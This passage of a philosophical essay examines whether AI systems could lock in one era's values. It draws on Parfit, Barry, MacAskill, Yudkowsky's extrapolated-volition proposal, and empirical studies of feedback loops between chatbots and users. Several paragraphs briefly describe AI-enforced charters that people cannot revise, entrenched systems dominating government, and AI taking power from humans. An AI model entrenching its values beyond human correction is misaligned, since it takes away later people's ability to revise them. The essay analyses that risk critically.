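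The planners in the book are far more deliberate about shaping later generations than any real AI company, and far better at it. But a company that trains a chatbot to be polite and tolerant could have a little of the same effect by accident, and people might find it harder to object to an influence that nobody chose.

A more modest view is that we owe later people options, because we can't know their tastes. *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, an outline of the political philosopher's argument, holds that it would be unfair to pre-empt their choices about what makes a life good, so we should leave them a world that can support many different ideas of a good life. They will need food, clean water, housing, health care and education whatever they value. Barry adds that they should be able to live in a world where nature is not wholly subordinate to consumption, which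 seems to go slightly beyond neutrality.

Barry's standard has the same gap as the child's right to an open future. A society could meet the standard by keeping its rivers clean and its schools well funded, even if AI tutors taught every child to want the same life.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people who don't exist yet can have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes two theories. On the will theory, a person has a right only if she can demand or waive it, so people in the remote future have no rights against us. On the interest theory, rights protect a person's interests, whether or not she can defend them herself. Future people will have interests when they are alive, and we can damage those interests now.

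The interest theory seems better, since a baby can't waive a right either. But according to the encyclopedia entry, future people's rights will depend on the interests they have at the time, and we partly shape those interests. If we raised people to have no interest in thinking for themselves, we might seem to have violated none of their rights. The theory therefore needs some interests that people have however they are raised. Food is an obvious one. The ability to question what one has learned is a reasonable second, because someone with mistaken values needs it whatever the mistake is.

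### Where the comparison with children fails

A child usually has a guardian who knows her and loves her, but people who will be born in 2100 have no such guardian today. The encyclopedia entry mentions proposals for trustees, special offices and constitutional limits to represent them, and these could stop some reckless decisions. But a trustee can't ask unborn people anything or notice that they are unhappy. She has to rely on her own idea of what they will want, and she holds office among living people, who can vote when the unborn can't.

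A child also gains a voice gradually, whereas future people will say nothing for decades and then speak with full adult authority, perhaps too late for anyone to act on their objections. Today's children partly make up for this, since they will live alongside people we will never meet. We still have power over people living in 2200 that they don't have over us, because nothing they do can make our lives better or worse.

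The most puzzling difference is that our choices also decide who will exist. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, notes that each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and the effect spreads until, after a century or two, nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born if railways and cars had never been invented. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a more recent example, the European Union's student exchange programme, which may have led to more than a million births. The ten-year-old's two plans also affect who will be born, since she will meet different people in an orchestra than in a football club.

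In Parfit's main example, a community uses up its resources. Compared with conserving them, this makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The people who live in those later centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation. So the choice makes none of them worse off, although most people feel that something is wrong with it.

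Locking in values raises the same problem. Suppose people now set up AI systems to enforce a fixed moral code. The people alive in 2226 will owe their existence to that decision, among many others, so they can't say that they would have been freer without it.

Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is worse if the people in it are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This works well for resources, because hunger is bad by almost any standard, but less well for values. People under the fixed code might rate their lives at 9 out of 10 because the code teaches contentment, while the different people in a more argumentative society might rate theirs at 7. If we go by the ratings, the fixed code is better. The girl's parents had this difficulty with her later gratitude, and it is worse here because the people giving the two ratings could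 never have been the same person.

The non-identity problem doesn't make lock-in harmless. Many of the people who would live under it for the next several decades already exist, including the ten-year-old, who will be 84 in 2100. People born later can also have a complaint. On what the encyclopedia entry calls a weak person-affecting view, what matters is how we treat whoever comes to exist, and we can wrong them without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If we leave them unable to question what they learned, we deny them something we owe to everyone. This is close to the weak reading of the right to an open future.

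### How one period's values could last

Developers train AI models on text and judgments from a particular time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that any set of aims written today will leave out things that people later recognise as important. In its example, a system from 2026 gives too little weight to the possible feelings of digital minds. By 2050 people see this as a serious mistake, but such systems already dominate government decisions and are too entrenched to change.

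Today's models almost certainly omit something important. It is much less certain that the omission will become entrenched, because companies replace their models often and train the new ones on newer text. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that moral systems depend on a society's history and on conditions such as scarcity and outside threats, which is a reason to expect that text to keep changing. The paper treats people's capacity for pain, injury and death as fairly fixed, because it is biological and not a matter of convention. Retrained models should therefore roughly keep up with people's values, unless somebody deliberately stops the retraining or the models influence the people they learn from.

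Rulers have often tried to bind their successors with constitutions, endowments and oaths, but they had to rely on other people, who died, reinterpreted their instructions or refused to follow them. An AI system could apply a charter in the same way for as long as its machines kept running. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists developments that could have extremely persistent effects. The first is institutions that artificial general intelligence would enforce, followed by a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways.

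Jefferson's argument would fail if people were immortal. He derived his 19-year limit on charters from a table of deaths, so a charter would never expire if the majority who wrote it never died.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the longer paper behind that summary, he estimates that about a third of the uncertainty over how well or badly the future goes, measured as expected variance in its value, will be resolved this century. He thinks most of this will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. The figure is a personal judgment that nobody could check, but it shows how seriously he takes the possibility.

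Enforcing a code may also fail to preserve the values behind it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who use AI systems that prevent them from acting selfishly. At first this helps, because people who are willing to cooperate if others do can trust one another. But the constraint also gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of willing cooperators falls over time, and in populations that start out mixed, people eventually stop using the technology. Cooperation can last, however, if people can refuse to deal with one another. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that a charter could keep people's behaviour the same while fewer and fewer of them believed in it.

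Hughes (2025), in *Are Children The Future?*, argues against giving such distant possibilities much weight. He considers projections beyond 2100 highly speculative and would therefore heavily discount the value of future lives. He wants policy to start from the well-being of living people and their near-term future selves. This is a fair objection to precise claims about the year 3000, but it is weaker against general concern about lock-in, because if AI does narrow people's values, it will affect children who are alive now, and some of the effects may already be measurable.

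### A loop between users and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure feedback loops between people and AI models. It proposes that models learn beliefs from people, repeat those beliefs to people, and then learn them again in a stronger form, without either side recognizing the beliefs as its own.

They first built a mathematical model in which a group tries to estimate an unknown quantity. One member is an AI system and the other N − 1 are its users. At each step, every member makes their own slightly inaccurate measurement. The users tell the AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, and the users combine that with their own measurements. The users never talk to one another. The AI trusts each user's belief to a degree λ₁, and each user trusts the AI to a degree λ₂. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief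 as much as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it.

The mistake is double counting. A user treats the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains what she told the AI earlier. Each time a belief goes from the AI to all its users and back, the loop multiplies its weight by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this number is 0.9, a belief that enters the loop once loses influence with each trip, and new measurements gradually lead the group to the truth. If it is 1.1, the same belief counts about 117 times as much after fifty trips. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh it, so the group becomes more and more certain of conclusions based on its early errors. Qiu, He and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the group fails to reach the truth if the number is above 1 and reaches it otherwise. In all 15 simulated runs with the number set at 1.1, the group settled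 on a false value.

With 100 users, the threshold is low: λ₁ and λ₂ need only be above 0.1. Whether it is even lower for a chatbot with millions of users depends on how the AI spreads its trust. If the AI simply averages its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), so the number of users cancels out and the loop amplifies itself only if λ₂ is above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues accept that people scale down their trust as groups grow. A child asking about something new to her might easily trust a chatbot that much, though an adult who knows the subject well may never do so.

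The model also assumes that the quantity being estimated has a true value. Whether a girl should put her family before her career may have no correct answer, so we can't use the proof to conclude that a society has locked in the wrong one. The double counting could still make people more certain than their reasons justify.

Next, the researchers simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave these agents opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations, and whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure by her own ideals because she did not retire. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert. It was the same language model, summarising the agents' opinions.

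The agents' opinions converged on all four topics. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, and every group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two opposed camps, averaging about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs. But all the agents were copies of one model, received no new evidence and had been told whom to trust, so they may have agreed more readily than people would. The simulation shows how the loop could work but gives little evidence of how strong it is.

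### Did real conversations become less varied?

For evidence about people, Qiu, He and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. A language model then extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

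To measure variety, the researchers arranged all the concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad groups nearer the root. They took pairs of concepts from people's messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the size of the whole tree and T<sub>uv</sub> is the size of the smallest branch containing concepts u and v, then

$$D = \frac{\log T - \log \mathbb{E}\left[T/T_{uv}\right]}{\log T}$$

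where the average is over random pairs. The score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are the same. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, a score of 0.5 means that people's ideas fit on a branch of roughly 2,300.

They tested two predictions. The first was that variety would fall over time. The variety of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, so the evidence was mixed. The second was that the trend would turn downwards whenever the website switched to a new version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. The website switched versions once for GPT-4 and twice for GPT-3.5, and on the main measure the trend turned downwards all three times. Looking for a sudden change in the trend is sensible because most other influences on what people talk about change gradually.

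The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was fragile. The change was not statistically significant on four of the six measures, and on one of those four it was an increase. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for language, how long each person had been using the site and other differences. Among these users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall on the main measure was just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

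Qiu, He and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent data. For example, it may be better at some tasks, and users may bring it more of those. To separate the explanations, a company would have to give some users a version trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical version without that training. The researchers note that AI companies are well placed to run such experiments.

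Even a clear causal result would not show lock-in. The study measured the range of subjects and ideas in people's messages, and people can write about fewer things without coming to agree about them. They can also become more alike for good reasons, as when a false rumour dies out. Most importantly, lock-in means that change has become very hard, and a single year of conversations can't show that. The study doesn't show that chatbots have narrowed anyone's values, but it does give a reason to keep measuring.

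### Nine centuries of moral change

A year earlier, in *ProgressGym*, the same lead author and colleagues had proposed a possible remedy, which was for AI systems to learn how moral views change so that they would not simply reinforce present views (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to make 18 language models, a small one and a large one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for people of the time. They described each model's values with 19 numbers based on its answers to moral questions.

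They then set three tasks for an AI system as it moved through the centuries:

- Follow: keep its values close to those of each century in turn.
- Predict: come close to the values of later centuries before seeing them.
- Coevolve: learn from people while also influencing them, and bring them closer to the values that later centuries really held.

The simplest method retrained the system on each new century's answers. The others extended the recent trend and trained the system on the answers people seemed likely to give next. The researchers tried each method with two standard ways of training a model on people's preferences, RLHF and DPO. RLHF first builds a separate model to score answers, while DPO learns directly from people's comparisons. The table gives the best score for each combination, with RLHF before DPO. Higher scores are better.

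| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update each century | 4.3 / 7.0 | 23.3 / 31.7 | 38.6 / 36.7 |
| Extrapolate one century ahead | 6.2 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 31.3 | failed / 36.5 |
| Extrapolate two centuries ahead | 6.8 / 6.7 | 29.5 / 30.1 | failed / 39.0 |

"Failed" means that training damaged the system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. No method was best throughout. With DPO, a system that only kept up with present values predicted later values slightly better than systems designed to predict them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues call the results "exploratory and far from conclusive".

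One reason for caution is that the "thirteenth-century" model was really Llama 3, a 2024 model that had already learned from the modern internet before being further trained on old texts. The researchers acknowledge that their models reflected historical changes in values only to a limited degree, and if the models barely differed from century to century, a method that assumed no change would score well. They also acknowledge that the collection of texts had a limited cultural range, and nearly all of it was in English.

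A deeper problem is that the scoring counts whatever people came to believe next as progress. If slavery had returned in the nineteenth century, a system would have scored higher by helping to bring it back. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues chose this approach to avoid assuming which direction is better, but a system that pushes people towards a predicted future has to assume that future is worth reaching. By 2025 the lead author had moved on from studying reconstructed centuries to studying real conversations, which seem a better place to look for the problem the remedy was meant to solve.

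### Extrapolating, waiting and revising

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid making the morality of 2004 permanent. He thought that people might one day look back on some ordinary practice, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school, with the horror they now feel about slavery. The AI system he proposed would try to foresee such regret and act on it early: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". It could also replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes called for it.

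Extrapolation works less well when people could develop in several directions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who must say how to build an AI system. He would need years of education first, and his design would depend on how he developed, much as the two schools would produce different women. Yudkowsky proposed that the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide where humanity's course is unpredictable. This is probably the best feature of the proposal, though it means the system gives the least guidance where values are least formed.

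The proposal also gives the present generation a special role, because the system would start from the wishes of people alive when it was built. Its programmers would choose the first method of extrapolation, and Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable choices might lead to different final results. He first suggested that the system should need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. Later in the same essay, he dropped this rule from the starting design because he feared it would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

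Toby Ord, another philosopher, proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then take time for a Long Reflection. According to *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, people would use this period to decide what to do with humanity's potential, and its supporters would hold off on enhancing human beings in the meantime. In some early discussions, people imagined that it might last 10,000 years or more. MacAskill has a similar idea, which he calls viatopia. *The Last Step*, a commentator's essay, describes it as a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views flourish and many futures remain possible. Any commitments people made along the way would be explicitly temporary.

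Waiting made sense for the girl's genetic test because she would soon be able to decide for herself, but a long reflection has no such person to wait for. By Jefferson's count, the adult majority would be replaced more than 500 times in 10,000 years, and those who finished the reflection would have grown up under whatever rules governed it. Somebody would also need enough power to stop anyone from taking an irreversible step in all that time, and that power could itself become the lock-in that the reflection was supposed to prevent. Holding off for a few decades on particular steps, such as putting AI systems permanently in charge of a constitution, would be easier to arrange and much less dangerous.

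Developers could instead design systems to be revised. *Bounded Morality* (2026) recommends systems whose moral reasoning expands as their capacity grows. But it defines progress as doing better by a fixed moral objective within fixed limits, so a system could improve greatly by that standard without ever reconsidering that objective. For later generations, it matters more that people can change the objective themselves.

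An expiry date is the most concrete way to arrange this. Suppose that changing an AI system's charter requires the consent of three bodies, each of which independently agrees half the time. A charter that stands until all three agree to repeal it survives seven attempts out of eight, while one that expires unless all three agree to renew it lapses seven times out of eight. Jefferson was right that the default makes a large difference, but in this calculation a good charter is as likely to lapse as a bad one.

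### Values that should be hard to undo

Under Jefferson's rule, the American Constitution's clause about returning fugitive slaves would have expired in about 1808. The 1865 constitutional ban on slavery would have expired in 1884. Few people would want such a ban to depend on a vote every 19 years.

Madison, replying to Jefferson, gave one reason to let the dead bind the living. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his argument that the living can claim the earth only in its natural state, and that "improvements made by the dead form a charge against the living" who benefit from them. He was writing about property and debts, but people can inherit moral improvements too. Those who abolished slavery did so for their descendants as well as themselves, and meant abolition to last.

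Benefit to later generations does not by itself justify a permanent ban on slavery, since a conqueror's heirs also benefit from what he did. A better reason is that slavery takes away a person's power to live by her own values, whatever they turn out to be. Someone who wants later generations to form their own values can therefore support the ban without contradiction. A charter that fixed everyone's religion would be different, because people who disagree about religion can each live by their own view if nobody imposes one.

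Even a ban on slavery contains judgments that later people may want to revise. A ban written now might protect only human beings. If some digital minds turned out to have feelings, an AI system that enforced the ban's exact words would leave them unprotected. It may be best to make such a ban very hard to weaken but easier to extend. This isn't neutral either, because every extension limits what someone else may do, and people disagree bitterly about who deserves protection.

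An AI system that refuses to pass on values still shapes the values of later generations. If a child asks an assistant whether slavery was wrong and it tells her only that opinions differ, she learns that the question is open, or perhaps that morality is a matter of taste. Millions of children who heard the same answer would share that view, and the assistant's developers would be as responsible for it as for any other view the assistant passed on.

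Lewis's distinction between handing on values and moulding people is useful here, though he went on to conclude that only objective values could prevent the rule of planners. He believed that these values survive in humanity's moral traditions. Those traditions have included defences of slavery, so appealing to them can't settle what to teach. But developers can adopt part of Lewis's standard without accepting that values are objective. They can have the assistant say that slavery was wrong, give the user reasons that the developers themselves accept, and let the user argue back.

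*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that preventing catastrophes such as extinction should not be almost the only priority, partly because people can also shape the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. If this is right, anyone who is sure of her values has a strong reason to make them last, and even the people most worried about lock-in may be tempted to use it. An abolitionist in 1800 could have reasoned this way, but so could a slaveholder, who might have felt just as certain. So certainty is a poor guide to what people should make permanent. A better test is whether people with very different values would all need a rule in order to live by their own values. They would need a ban on slavery, but not most of what an assistant might teach a child about work, religion or music.
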